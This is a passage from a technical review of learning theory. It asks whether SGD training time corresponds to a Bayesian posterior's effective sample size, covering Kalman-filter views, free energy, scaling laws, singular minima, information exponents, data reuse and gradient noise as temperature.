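Natural gradient descent achieves this by multiplying each gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. That matrix describes how sensitive the model's predictions are to each change in the parameters, so the method takes small steps in sensitive directions and large steps in insensitive ones. *Online Natural Gradient as a Kalman Filter* (Ollivier, 2017) compares the method with the Kalman filter, a standard engineering tool for estimating an unknown quantity, such as a vehicle's position, from noisy readings. The filter maintains a Gaussian approximation to the posterior and updates the mean and covariance after each reading.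 If the unknown quantity is a set of fixed parameters, each training example serves as one reading.

Ollivier proves that natural gradient descent with learning rate 1/(t + 1) is identical to this filter. The two produce the same parameters at every step, and the filter's covariance equals the inverse Fisher matrix divided by t + 1. (The running estimate of the Fisher matrix must use the same rate, and its starting value must be the inverse covariance of the prior.) Estimating the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, from a prior that also has variance 1, shows why the rate must fall. After t observations the posterior mean is their sum divided by t + 1, and one can compute it step by step:

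new mean = old mean + (observation − old mean)/(t + 1)

This is a gradient step on the squared error with learning rate 1/(t + 1). Each new observation moves the mean less, because it is a smaller part of the total evidence.

For a linear model with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the filter computes the exact posterior, so t steps give the posterior for t samples. For a neural network, the filter uses a linear approximation of the network around the current parameters. Ollivier's theorem still holds in this case, but the two algorithms it equates only approximate the posterior.

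Practitioners rarely let the learning rate fall as 1/t, and Ollivier notes that this schedule is often too slow, especially when training starts far from a good solution. A larger learning rate corresponds to a filter with fading memory, which gives older observations less weight. At a constant learning rate η, each step multiplies the weight of everything earlier by 1 − η, and the total weight stays at 1/η. With η = 0.01, the learner always has the equivalent of 100 observations, even after a million steps. After 500 steps, the weight of the prior has fallen below 1%.

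In this setting the effective sample size is 1/η_t, where η_t is the current learning rate. If the rate falls as 1/√t, the learner uses about the last √t observations, so a million steps give an effective sample size of about a thousand. At a constant rate η, n(t) doesn't increase, so longer training cannot get the filter past a critical sample size above 1/η. Ollivier also gives a variant that adds a pull towards the prior mean and a matching term in the Fisher matrix. This preserves the weight of the prior, but old data still lose weight as training continues.

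### An SGD step as a Gaussian update

Ordinary SGD does not use the Fisher matrix, yet it also has an exact Gaussian reading. Balsubramani (2026), in *Exact information accounting for SGD methods*, starts from a Gaussian centred on the current parameters w_t with a fixed covariance Σ. He replaces the loss by its tangent at w_t, a linear function whose slope is the gradient g. He then multiplies the Gaussian by exp(−η g·w), as if this linear function were the log-likelihood of a new observation with inverse temperature η. Completing the square gives another Gaussian with the same covariance and a new centre

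w_{t+1} = w_t − η Σ g

If Σ is the identity matrix, this is the usual SGD step. The derivation works for any differentiable loss, including that of a neural network.

It is so general because a linear function carries little information. Its slope determines which way the centre of the Gaussian moves, but it has no curvature to determine how much the Gaussian should narrow. The covariance after a million steps is therefore the same as at the start, whereas an ordinary Gaussian posterior would have kept narrowing as the data accumulated.

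Balsubramani also derives the step from a proper Gaussian likelihood. Each observation then narrows the distribution, so the learner must "reheat" it with added noise to restore Σ before the next observation. The added noise again causes forgetting, as in the Kalman filter with a constant learning rate. This reading therefore supports treating each step as a small Bayesian update, but not adding up the steps to obtain a sample size.

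The same paper offers another measure of progress. Take any fixed point u, and let I_t be half the squared distance from w_t to u. For plain SGD,

η g·(w_t − u) = I_t − I_{t+1} + η² ‖g‖²/2

Balsubramani calls the running total of ‖g‖²/2 the intrinsic time of the run. He finds that intrinsic time gives the same forecasts of the loss as the step count wherever it grows as a power of the number of steps. He acknowledges that the equality is classical, since it follows from expanding the square, and that the new part is the Bayesian meaning of its terms.

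### The free energy as a sum of prediction losses

One identity connects learning speed to the posterior without any Gaussian assumption. The probability of a whole dataset is the probability of the first example, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

F_n = −log p(x_1) − log p(x_2 | x_1) − … − log p(x_n | x_1, …, x_{n−1})

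The left side is the free energy. Each term on the right is a Bayesian learner's loss on the next example after conditioning on all the earlier ones. The free energy is therefore the area under the Bayesian learning curve, with sample size on the horizontal axis.

By Watanabe's formula, the expected excess loss on the next example after n examples is about λ/n at β = 1. Adding up λ/i from i = 1 to n gives roughly λ log n, which is where the complexity penalty comes from. The penalty for a high λ builds up gradually, through worse predictions while the model is still learning.

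*A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (Lyle, Schut and colleagues, 2020) uses the identity to relate training speed to the marginal likelihood, e^{−F_n}. "Training speed" here means the number of data points a model needs to predict accurately. The marginal likelihood is the probability the model gives the data, and statisticians comparing models prefer the one with the higher value. A model that predicts well after few examples has a small area under its curve and so a high marginal likelihood.

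For linear models, gradient descent can estimate the area. For each i, Lyle and colleagues draw initial weights from the prior, train to convergence on the first i − 1 examples, and record the squared error on example i. They then add up the errors. The negative of this sum is, on average and up to a constant, a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. The bound is loose because each prediction comes from one sampled set of weights instead of an average over the posterior, and averaging the predictions of several trained models tightens it. The procedure relies on an earlier proof that, in linear regression with more weights than examples and no noise, gradient descent started from a draw from the prior ends at an exact draw from the posterior. It also works for infinitely wide neural networks, which train like linear models.

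In a test with 15 informative features and 15 uninformative ones, the exact marginal likelihood and all the estimates chose the same best model. But this theorem doesn't involve training time, because gradient descent runs to convergence on each subset. The variable is still the sample size.

Lyle and colleagues conjecture that the sum of minibatch losses over one ordinary SGD run plays a similar role in deep networks. They trained several networks on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, and found that a lower sum was associated with a lower test loss. They call this evidence preliminary. In single-pass training, the sum is the same kind of quantity as the free energy, since every batch is new when the network predicts it. However, the predictions come from SGD rather than the posterior. From the second epoch onwards, the sum also includes losses on examples the network has already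 used.

*A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) reports an objection by Lotfi and colleagues to a related paper in which "training speed" meant the number of steps needed to reach a given training error. A model can take more steps to converge and still have the higher marginal likelihood if its early predictions are better. Suppose model A has a loss of 1 on each of its first 20 examples and 0.1 on each of the next 80, while model B has a loss of 0.4 on each of its first 50 and 0.1 on each of the next 50. Model A reaches its final accuracy much sooner, but its total loss is 28 and model B's is 25, so the data are about 20 times as probable under model B. Even where steps and samples correspond exactly, the free energy can't be used to tell when a model finishes learning, because it depends on the whole learning curve.

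### Time and data resolve different numbers of modes

The ridge comparison held the features fixed, so it did not show what a larger dataset would add. In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024) treat training time and sample size as separate variables in a solvable linear model. They rank the directions of the squared error from steepest to shallowest and call each one a mode. Based on measurements of real image data, they assume that the curvature of mode k falls as k^{−b} and its share of the signal as k^{−a}.

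Gradient flow learns mode k after a time proportional to one over its curvature, which is k^b. By time t it has learned about t^{1/b} modes, and the signal in the remaining modes gives a loss of about t^{−(a−1)/b}. Now let the training time be unlimited and the dataset finite. Then n examples can determine only about n directions, and the loss is about n^{−(a−1)}. (For very easy tasks, with a above 2b + 1, the exponent is −2b instead, but Bordelon and colleagues say that natural data rarely meet this condition.)

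Equating the numbers of modes gives

n(t) ∝ t^{1/b}

With b = 1.25, a value they used in simulations, doubling the training time is equivalent to using about 1.74 times as much data. They measured b of about 2 for a residual network on CIFAR-5M, a large set of small images, when they treated the network as linear around its initial weights. At that value, quadrupling the training time is equivalent to using only twice as much data.

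The ridge comparison gives a one-to-one rate while this model gives a power law because different things limit the Bayesian learner. If the labels are noisy, the posterior mean recovers a mode only once nτ²/σ² exceeds one over the mode's curvature. This gives about n^{1/b} modes, just as training for time t gives t^{1/b}, so the training time that matches n examples is proportional to n. The estimate of n modes ignores label noise and counts only how many directions the examples determine. As the noise variance goes to zero, the posterior mean approaches the smallest weights that fit the data exactly, which is also where gradient flow from zero ends. The exchange rate therefore depends on the label noise as well as the optimizer.

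In single-pass training, SGD can extract far less from its examples than a posterior conditioned on them could. The number of examples consumed, tB, the obvious candidate for n, can therefore be much too large. Bordelon and colleagues show that fresh batches remove the limit set by data, leaving training time and model size as the remaining limits, with small batches adding some variance. If b = 2 and each batch holds one example, a million steps resolve on the order of a thousand modes, while a posterior conditioned on the same million noise-free examples could resolve on the order of a million.

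With repeated data, training at first follows the single-pass curve, and the gap between training and test loss grows gradually. By time t, the model has learned about t^{1/b} modes. More training helps until that number approaches the number of samples, n, after which the dataset limits further improvement. Models trained on larger datasets therefore take longer to start overfitting.

These exponents assume that the features stay fixed during training. Bordelon and colleagues also trained several ordinary networks for 64 epochs, letting the features change, and the loss improved with computation at a substantially different rate from the linear prediction. *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) derives a new time exponent for such networks. Suppose the loss falls as t^{−r} with fixed features, with r below 1, and as t^{−q} when features change. In the derivation, the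 effective curvature of each mode grows at a rate proportional to its original curvature times the remaining loss, so it rises as t^{1−q}. The progress along the mode accumulates as t^{2−q}, which takes the place of t in the fixed-feature formula. Consistency requires q = r(2 − q), so

q = 2r/(1 + r)

With a = 1.5 and b = 1.25, the exponent r is 0.4, q is about 0.57, and the data exponent in the same linear model is 0.5. If feature learning left the data exponent unchanged, n(t) would grow as t^{1.14} instead of t^{0.8}, and an extra step would be worth more late in training than early on. A rate calibrated on a network with fixed features could therefore imply that the value of a step falls during training when it actually rises.

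### What the Gaussian assumption leaves out

The Bayesian equivalences for ridge regression, the Kalman filter and trained linear models rely on a quadratic loss or a Gaussian posterior, and Balsubramani's update uses a Gaussian from the start. A Gaussian has one peak, so no simpler solution with a lower λ competes with a more accurate one. The results therefore describe how the learner settles into a single phase.

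The calculation also fails inside a phase when the model is singular. In a direction where the curvature c is zero, the fraction 1 − e^{−ct} is zero at every t, although the loss may still rise in that direction through higher powers of the distance. Those higher powers then determine both the gradient path and how the posterior narrows, and the Gaussian results don't guarantee that the two happen at the same rate. The chain rule still holds because it needs only the rules of probability, but it is indexed by examples and doesn't include training steps.

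## Single-pass SGD in singular models

In single-pass training, one can compare the network at every step with the posterior on the examples it has used so far. This makes single-pass training the most favourable case for the hypothesis. In an online discussion of singular learning theory, a reader noted that modern transformers often see each example only once and suggested that this should narrow the gap between SGD and the Bayesian account. The researcher answering questions broadly agreed. In regular models, SGD matches the posterior almost perfectly, but in singular models the match can fail both near a solution and on the way to one.

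### Stochastic approximation and the invertible Hessian

In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published stochastic approximation, a method for finding where a function equals zero when every measurement of it is noisy. Single-pass SGD applies this method to the gradient of the population loss. The learning rates must sum to infinity so that the parameters can move any distance, but their squares must have a finite sum so that the effect of the noise eventually vanishes. A learning rate proportional to 1/t at step t meets both conditions.

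The results with that rate depend heavily on the constant in front of it. Around 1990 Boris Polyak and David Ruppert independently proposed a remedy, which is to let the rate fall more slowly than 1/t and to average all the parameters that the run visits. After n examples, the error of this average is approximately Gaussian with covariance

H⁻¹ S H⁻¹ / n

Here H is the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of the population loss at its minimum, and S is the covariance of the gradient noise from one example. If the loss is minus the log-probability and the model contains the true distribution, H and S both equal the Fisher information matrix I, and the covariance simplifies to I⁻¹/n.

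By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior of a regular model has the same covariance when n is large. The averaged parameters therefore typically miss the truth by about the width of the posterior. With d parameters, their expected excess loss is d/(2n), which is also the Bayesian learner's generalisation error in such a model. To leading order, the number of examples consumed is the effective sample size, with no conversion factor. (If the model does not contain the true distribution, the two covariances separate. The posterior's is H⁻¹/n, while that of the averaged parameters keeps the factor S.)

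Both theorems require H to be invertible. In a singular model, H is not invertible at the solution because the loss has zero curvature in at least one direction. In the model y = abx, for example, H has a zero eigenvalue everywhere on the cross of perfect solutions, and every entry of H is zero at the centre of the cross. So the formulas give no finite variance in the flat directions, however large n is.

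### A degenerate minimum runs on a different clock

A one-parameter model shows what replaces the classical match. Let the excess loss be K(w) = w^{2k}, where k is a whole number. The loss is quadratic when k = 1, and a higher k makes it flatter near the minimum. The LLC is 1/(2k).

With a flat prior, and with the population loss in place of the sample loss, the posterior is proportional to exp(−n w^{2k}). Its mean excess loss is exactly 1/(2kn), so it falls as 1/n for every k. Gradient flow from w = 1 behaves differently. It obeys dw/dt = −2k w^{2k−1}, and solving this equation gives an excess loss of

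- e^{−4t} for k = 1
- (1 + 8t)^{−2} for k = 2
- (1 + 24t)^{−3/2} for k = 3

Setting each of these equal to 1/(2kn) gives the sample size at which the posterior has the same mean excess loss as the flow:

| Elapsed time t | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 20 | 21 |
| 10 | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1,640 | 620 |
| 100 | 2.6 × 10^173 | 160,000 | 20,000 |

This arithmetic is the report's own and leaves out gradient noise. At t = 1 the three columns nearly agree, so a conversion from training time to sample size calibrated there would seem to work for all three models. By t = 10 the bowl is fourteen orders of magnitude ahead of the other two. At later times, doubling the training time is equivalent to having four times as much data when k = 2 and about 2.8 times as much when k = 3. Changing the learning rate by a constant factor cannot reconcile these, because the powers of t differ.

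The conversion from training time to sample size can differ between parameters in the same network. If the loss is u² + v⁴ and both parameters start at 1, the flow at t = 10 has the same total excess loss as a posterior on about 4,900 samples. But two thirds of the posterior's excess loss comes from u, whereas nearly all of the flow's comes from v. The ridge comparison had a similar mismatch between axes of different curvature, but a theorem about early stopping still kept the two risks within a constant factor of each other. In singular models, the power of t itself changes with k.

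Lowering the learning rate during training again changes how elapsed time relates to the number of examples. With a rate of 1/t, the steps add up to an elapsed time of roughly log n, which is only 13.8 after a million examples. When k = 2, gradient flow for that long matches a posterior on about 3,100 samples. A rate proportional to t^{−1/k} would do better for k of 2 or more, because it makes the excess loss of the flow fall as 1/n, like the posterior's. For k = 1, the same rule gives the 1/t schedule of the Kalman filter, with a suitable constant. The exponent 1/k is twice the LLC, so the schedule that makes training time proportional to sample size depends on the degeneracy of the solution. An engineer would have to know that degeneracy before training, and no single schedule would suit both u and v.

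Omitting noise matters most for k = 1. In a quadratic bowl, noise would keep the excess loss of a real single-pass run near the classical 1/n, so it would not reach e^{−40} after a few thousand examples. Noise would also affect the flatter minima, though not necessarily in the same way. For example, in the model y = w^k x with k ≥ 2, the gradient noise shrinks to zero as w does.

### The information exponent

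All of these runs began on a slope that led to the solution. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020) point out in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* that classical theory for a fixed number of parameters can often assume such a start by ignoring an initial "burn-in" period. They studied the case where the number of parameters is large and the burn-in takes up most of the run.

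The simplest setting is now known as the single-index model. Each input x is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers, and the label is y = f(θ·x) plus noise, where θ is an unknown unit vector. The function f is known, and training adjusts a unit vector w to find θ. The overlap m = w·θ measures progress, from 0 for no information to 1 for a perfect answer. A random w has an overlap of about 1/√d, so m starts very close to 0 when d is large.

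The population loss depends on w only through m. Ben Arous and colleagues expand it around m = 0 and call the degree of the first non-constant term the information exponent, written p here. For Gaussian inputs, p is the lowest degree of a non-constant Hermite polynomial that correlates with f. (The first three are z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z.) When p is 3 or more, the first and second derivatives of the loss both vanish at m = 0.

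How long a run stays in this flat region follows from a short calculation. Write the learning rate as δ/d. Without noise, each step changes the overlap by about

(δ/d) · c · m^{p−1}

where c is a constant. For p = 1 the push does not depend on m, and the run escapes in about d/δ steps. For p = 2 the overlap grows exponentially, and escape takes about (d log d)/δ steps. For p of 3 or more the push is tiny at first, and escape takes about d^{p/2}/δ steps.

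Noise makes the last case worse. After T steps, the random part of the gradients has moved the overlap by about δ√T/d. This must stay below the initial overlap of 1/√d, or the noise will overwhelm the signal, so δ can be at most about √(d/T). Substituting this maximum into T = d^{p/2}/δ gives T = d^{p−1}.

Ben Arous and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds, up to logarithmic factors, for runs that use one new example at each step:

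| Target f(z) | Information exponent p | Samples that single-pass SGD needs |
|---|---|---|
| z³ | 1 | d |
| z² | 2 | d log d |
| z³ − 3z | 3 | d² |

Subtracting 3z from the first target gives the third. With a thousand input dimensions, this raises the number of samples required from the order of a thousand to the order of a million.

Once the overlap is clearly above zero, the run needs only about d more samples, whatever p is. When p is 2 or more, the run therefore uses nearly all its data to reach that point. In simulations with 3,000 dimensions, the run for z³ − 3z from a random start used 30,000 samples per dimension, or 90 million in total. From an initial overlap of 0.5, runs on the same target converged rapidly with a budget of 500 samples per dimension.

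The starting point can also determine whether a run succeeds. Half of random starts have a negative initial overlap, and if p is odd, the gradient then pushes the overlap back towards zero. The theorems therefore assume a positive initial overlap.

Ben Arous and colleagues rescale w to length 1 after every step, which practitioners don't usually do. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) extends the lower bound of roughly d^{p−1} steps to ordinary SGD on two-layer networks. The flat region is also less common than the theorems might suggest, because many familiar functions, including the sigmoid and the ReLU, have p = 1, and SGD needs only about d samples for them.

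### The posterior needs far fewer samples

Statistically, a learner needs only about d samples to find θ, even when p is large. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) shows that a brute-force search over directions finds θ to within error ε from about d/ε² samples. The search would take far too long to run, but this does not affect the posterior.

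A rough free energy calculation explains why p matters so little to the posterior. On a sphere in d dimensions, the volume of directions with overlap m shrinks like (1 − m²)^{d/2}. Take f to be the Hermite polynomial of degree p, rescaled to variance 1, and let the noise also have variance 1. An overlap of m then lowers the population loss by m^p. With the population loss in place of the sample loss, as in the high-temperature limit, the posterior mass at overlap m is proportional to

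(1 − m²)^{d/2} exp(n m^p)

For p = 3, the posterior mass near m = 0.73 overtakes the mass near zero when n is about 0.98d. For p = 10, this happens at about 1.9d, while the number of samples single-pass SGD needs rises from d² to d⁹. SGD has to cross the flat region, whereas the posterior depends on the relative mass at the region's two ends.

Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017) also locate such transitions, but without this approximation, in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*. They prove a formula for the free energy per parameter when the number of samples and the number of parameters grow in a fixed ratio. One of their examples is a perceptron in which every weight is +1 or −1 and the label is the sign of the weighted sum. The posterior's prediction error jumps to zero at about 1.249 samples per weight. Approximate message passing,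 an efficient algorithm that repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight, reaches zero error only at about 1.493. Barbier and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that reaches it between these two ratios, an interval they call the hard phase.

In another example, the label says only whether the weighted sum is close to zero or far from it. The posterior does no better than guessing until there is one sample per weight, and then predicts perfectly. Message passing needs 1.566 samples per weight to predict perfectly. Barbier and colleagues also trained a standard neural network with two hidden layers on this task. It learned the rule only approximately and needed considerably larger training sets to do so.

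These transitions differ from the ones in Watanabe's formula, which keeps the number of parameters fixed while n grows. In his formula the penalty for a more accurate phase is Δλ log n, while here the penalty comes from a volume that shrinks exponentially with d. In both cases the posterior moves to the more accurate phase when the gain in fit outweighs the loss of volume.

Even when every step uses new data, SGD and the posterior can change phase at sample sizes that scale differently with the dimension d. For z³ − 3z, the posterior changes phase at about d samples and the network at about d². This is consistent with the weak version of the hypothesis, because the same uninformative region delays both learners. It is also consistent with the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, because the posterior changes phase first. However, as in the linear model with power-law data, tB greatly overstates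 the effective sample size. For example, a network that has used d^{1.5} examples is still in the phase that the posterior would leave at about d.

The strong version requires only some increasing function n(t), which could account for a delay but not for a change of order. A hypothetical target shows how the order could change. Suppose the label is the sum of a strong cubic feature in direction u and a weak quadratic feature in direction v, plus noise with variance 1. Both features are Hermite polynomials with variance 1, but the quadratic one has a coefficient of 0.1. The network has one unit for each feature, and the two units do not interact in the population loss.

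By the same rough calculation, the posterior finds u at about 0.98d samples and v at about 50d. For single-pass SGD, the information exponent is 3 for u and 2 for v. At the best learning rate for each, SGD needs about d² samples to find u and about d log d, up to a large constant factor, to find v, so it finds v first when d is large enough. Both of SGD's transitions have Bayesian antecedents. The posterior favors v over neither feature above 50d samples, and it favors both features over v alone above 0.98d. But SGD makes the 50d transition before the 0.98d transition, an order that no increasing n(t) can reproduce.

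### Using an example twice

The large requirement for z³ − 3z depends on how single-pass SGD uses the labels. With squared error, each gradient contains the label y only as a multiplier, so SGD can detect only correlations between y and functions of the input. The label z³ − 3z is uncorrelated with both z and z² − 1, which is why p is 3. However, its cube correlates with z, and its square correlates with z² − 1 because a label far from zero usually means that z is far from zero. Transforming the labels first would therefore make the problem easier.

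Damian and colleagues define the generative exponent as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. It is at most 2 for every Hermite polynomial, and it can be 2 even when the information exponent is infinite. For example, if the label is z multiplied by independent noise with mean zero, the label's average is zero for every z, but the average of its square is proportional to z².

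Two gradient steps on the same example implicitly transform its label. Consider a single unit σ(w·x) that starts at w = 0. The first step moves w to a multiple of yx. When the same x is used again, the unit's input w·x is proportional to y‖x‖². The second gradient contains yσ′(w·x), and because σ′ is nonlinear, powers such as y² and y³ appear in the update. If the second step used a new x, w·x would carry almost no information about the new label.

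Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, prove that two gradient steps on one batch of order d examples are enough to find the direction for a broad class of targets. In their experiment with z³ − 3z in 5,000 dimensions, two steps on the same 15,000 examples gave a clear overlap with the target direction, while using a fresh batch at each step gave none. Repetition did not help with the degree-4 Hermite polynomial, which is even. An even target gives the same label for θ and −θ, and gradient descent on a batch of this size cannot break this symmetry in any fixed number of steps.

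Later results removed most of the restrictions on the target. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer network can learn any polynomial f from about d samples, up to logarithmic factors, if SGD reuses its batches. *Repetita Iuvant* (Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues, 2024) shows that taking two gradient steps on each example before discarding it, which is still a single pass through the data, finds the direction for any polynomial with about d log² d samples. Targets that need more than a near-linear number of samples include sparse parities, in which the label depends on the product of the signs of a few inputs.

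The scheme of Arnaboldi and colleagues barely changes the amount of computation per example, but it reduces the number of samples required for z³ − 3z from about d² to nearly d. A formula for n(t) that used only the number of examples consumed would not capture this reduction.

For even targets, two steps on a fixed dataset are too few to beat single-pass SGD, but many steps can. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies the target z², both unchanged and with its large values cut off. Single-pass SGD needs about d log d samples in both cases. With the cut-off, gradient descent on a fixed dataset needs only about d. For unchanged z², full-batch training on the correlation loss (minus the product of the label and the network's output) has no such advantage. Gradient flow then converges to the top eigenvector of an average of y x xᵀ over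 the examples, and a few examples with very large labels pull this eigenvector towards their own inputs, which the cut-off prevents.

Kovačević and colleagues also prove that, with the cut-off and squared error, about d samples and log d gradient steps recover θ exactly. With enough samples per dimension, the ordinary posterior favours θ before the first step. The training time measures how long gradient descent takes to reach a phase the data already support.

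Reusing data does not always close the gap with the posterior. Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) studied even targets under heavy noise in *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps*. For the Hermite polynomial of degree 4, as the signal-to-noise ratio s goes to zero, the posterior needs at most about 1/s samples per dimension, while the best version of message passing needs about 1/s². Ignoring constants, at s = 0.01 the posterior would need at most about 100 samples per dimension and message passing about 10,000. In these models, message passing is optimal among first-order iterative methods, which include gradient descent, so further passes through the data would not help.

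They find a similar gap when the target is a sum of many hidden units and the learner has to tell them apart, the step that ends the long plateaus of soft committee machines. With K hidden units, the posterior needs about K samples per dimension, while message passing needs about K² samples per dimension for the Hermite polynomial of degree 4. Here the units not yet identified act as the noise.

However, targets with a generative exponent above 2 are mostly artificial. Defilippis and colleagues note that, apart from parities and similar functions, these targets need finely tuned cancellations that a small change to the target destroys. All of these theorems also assume Gaussian inputs, usually with independent coordinates, so they show that large gaps can occur but not how common those gaps are in practice.

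Whether reuse helps also depends on the learning rate. The transformed label enters the second step through the first learning rate times y‖x‖², where ‖x‖² is about d. If the first rate is much smaller than 1/d, the nonlinear terms are too weak to matter. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (Tsiolis, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2025) proves that a first rate of about 1/d lets SGD learn a polynomial from nearly d samples. If the rate is d^{−(p+1)/2} or lower, SGD again needs d^{p−1} samples, as if it had used each example only once.

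They also designed a variant that uses each example twice, first for a step on the output layer with learning rate η and then for a step on the first layer. For z³ − 3z, it needs roughly the smaller of d² and d/η² samples. In 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 million samples when η is 0.01 or less, a million when η is 0.1, and 10,000 when η is 1. A simulation in 50 dimensions showed the same two regimes. As long as η stays above about 1/√d, halving it quadruples the number of samples SGD needs, while the critical sample size of the posterior stays the same.

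## Whether learning rate and gradient noise act as temperature

The learning rate can change how many samples single-pass SGD needs. Another proposal treats it as part of a temperature. Each SGD step averages the gradient over only a few examples, which introduces a random error that grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. If this error acts like thermal noise, its size would determine the inverse temperature β, and therefore the product nβ, which determines which phase holds the most posterior mass.

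### From minibatch noise to a temperature

Suppose the gradients of single examples have variance v in every direction. Averaging over a batch of B examples reduces this to v/B. Each step multiplies the averaged gradient by the learning rate η, so it contains a random displacement with variance η²v/B. One unit of time takes 1/η steps, so the random displacements add variance ηv/B per unit of time.

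In physics, the Langevin equation describes a particle that slides downhill while random kicks disturb it. If the kicks add a variance of 2T per unit of time, the particle's position eventually follows a distribution proportional to exp(−L(w)/T), and T is its temperature. For SGD this makes T equal to ηv/(2B). A tempered posterior with a flat prior is proportional to exp(−nβL(w)), so the two distributions match when

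nβ = 2B/(ηv)

*SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (Sadrtdinov, Klimov and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier works that define the temperature of SGD as proportional to η/B, the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

In the invented example, the preferred phase changes from the simple phase A to the accurate phase B when nβ rises above about 1,457. With v = 1 and batches of 32, this corresponds to a learning rate of about 0.044. A network would settle in phase A at higher learning rates and in phase B at lower ones.

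The formula has an advantage over a curve drawn through the transitions of a single run, because its effective sample size comes from quantities that an engineer can set or measure. But the formula does not include training time.

### A constant temperature gives no sequence of stages

If η, B and v stay constant during training, so does nβ. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch size of 32, nβ is 6,400 throughout, and phase B has about 10^20 times the posterior mass of phase A from the start. A network might still spend thousands of steps in phase A on its way to the steady distribution. How long it stayed there would depend on the slopes and barriers it met, while the ratio of posterior masses would remain the same.

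*Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) makes the same point about networks whose output depends only on the direction of the weight vector. Under its assumptions, SGD on a sphere of fixed radius has a stationary distribution that minimizes the average loss minus T times the entropy, which measures how widely the distribution spreads. The temperature T is half the effective learning rate times the noise variance. With weight decay and a constant learning rate, T is proportional to the square root of the learning rate. In both cases, the training settings fix T for the whole run.

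The system cools only when the learning rate falls, the batch grows, or the gradients vary less from one example to the next. Halving the learning rate η or doubling the batch size B doubles nβ. If this cooling caused the stages, they would occur while the learning rate decayed and would be absent from runs at a constant rate. Warmup, which raises the learning rate at the start of training, would also push the network back towards simpler phases.

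However, models can learn in stages without a falling temperature. The single-index runs that Ben Arous and colleagues analysed stayed on a long plateau before the loss dropped, even though the learning rate was constant. Deep linear networks trained from small initial weights with full-batch gradient descent, which has no minibatch noise, also add ranks one at a time.

### Noise that falls with the loss

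However, v changes during training, so the noise can change even when the settings are constant. With squared error, the gradient for one example is its residual (the prediction minus the label) times the gradient of the network's output. *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics* (Zhang, Wu et al., 2026) shows that minibatch noise is therefore weighted by the squared residuals. Halving every residual divides the variance by four, so the temperature falls as the network learns.

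How far the temperature falls depends on the data. If the network can fit every training example, the gradient noise disappears at the solution. In single-pass training with noisy labels, the label noise keeps the gradient noise from reaching zero. For example, if the label noise has variance 1 and the network's squared error falls from 9 to 0, the total falls from 10 to 1, so nβ rises about tenfold and then stops rising.

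This kind of cooling cannot easily explain a sequence of stages, because the noise falls only after the loss has fallen. On a plateau the loss barely changes, so the average squared residual barely changes either, and nβ stays near its value at the start of the plateau. Cooling therefore pauses during the plateau, when it would have to continue to bring about the next stage. The noise could still change if the output gradients changed while the errors did not, but a theory would then have to explain why the gradients change this way on every plateau.

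The noise also differs between directions, which can prevent SGD from sampling a tempered posterior at any temperature. Near the minimum of a regular model that contains the true distribution, the covariance of the single-example gradients equals the Hessian. Along an axis with curvature c, the pull towards the minimum and the noise variance are then both proportional to c. These effects cancel, so the parameter has a steady variance of about η/(2B) along every curved axis.

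The posterior's variance along an axis with curvature c is 1/(nβc), which depends on c, unlike SGD's. With η = 0.01 and batches of 32, matching SGD's variance would require nβ = 6,400 along an axis with curvature 1 and 640,000 along an axis with curvature 0.01. Along an axis where the loss is completely flat, SGD has no gradient and no noise, so the parameter stays where it was, while the posterior spreads along the whole axis.

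Sadrtdinov and colleagues measured a temperature instead of assuming a formula for it. They trained two versions of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a narrow one that could not fit every training image and a wide one that could. They trained each at many constant learning rates, for 1.6 million steps with batches of 128, and held the weight vector on a sphere to keep the effective learning rate constant. For each rate, they recorded the average training loss U that the run settled at and estimated the entropy S from the distances between the weights it visited. They then compared neighbouring learning rates to calculate the temperature as dU/dS, the change in loss per unit of entropy.

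In the narrow network, U and S levelled off at higher values when the learning rate was higher, and the fitted temperature rose steadily with the rate. This supports the idea that noise determines where a run settles. But the test was lenient because Sadrtdinov and colleagues chose each temperature to fit the measured curves. The idea could have failed only if no temperature fit the curves or if the fitted temperature did not rise with the learning rate. They also kept the batch size fixed, so they did not test the effect of B in the ratio η/B.

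By contrast, the wide network's loss and entropy kept falling at low learning rates, and dU/dS, now calculated from changes over training time, declined towards zero. dU/dS is a temperature only in equilibrium and can fall without any noise, so its decline at constant settings need not mean that the network was cooling. For example, when a cloud of starting points slides down a bowl of curvature c under gradient flow, its average excess loss shrinks as e^{−2ct} while its entropy falls at a constant rate, so dU/dS also shrinks as e^{−2ct}.

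The gradients are better evidence that the noise fell. In the wide network, the average size of a single batch's gradient decreased roughly as the 0.78th power of the full gradient's size, so the noise fell more slowly than the full gradient. It is still unknown whether such cooling ever triggers a transition, and Sadrtdinov and colleagues leave plateaus and sudden drops to future work.

### SGD as diffusion through a porous medium

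None of these formulas contains the LLC. Hennick and De Baerdemacker introduce it by modelling late training as diffusion through a porous medium, where the pores are the regions of parameter space with low loss.

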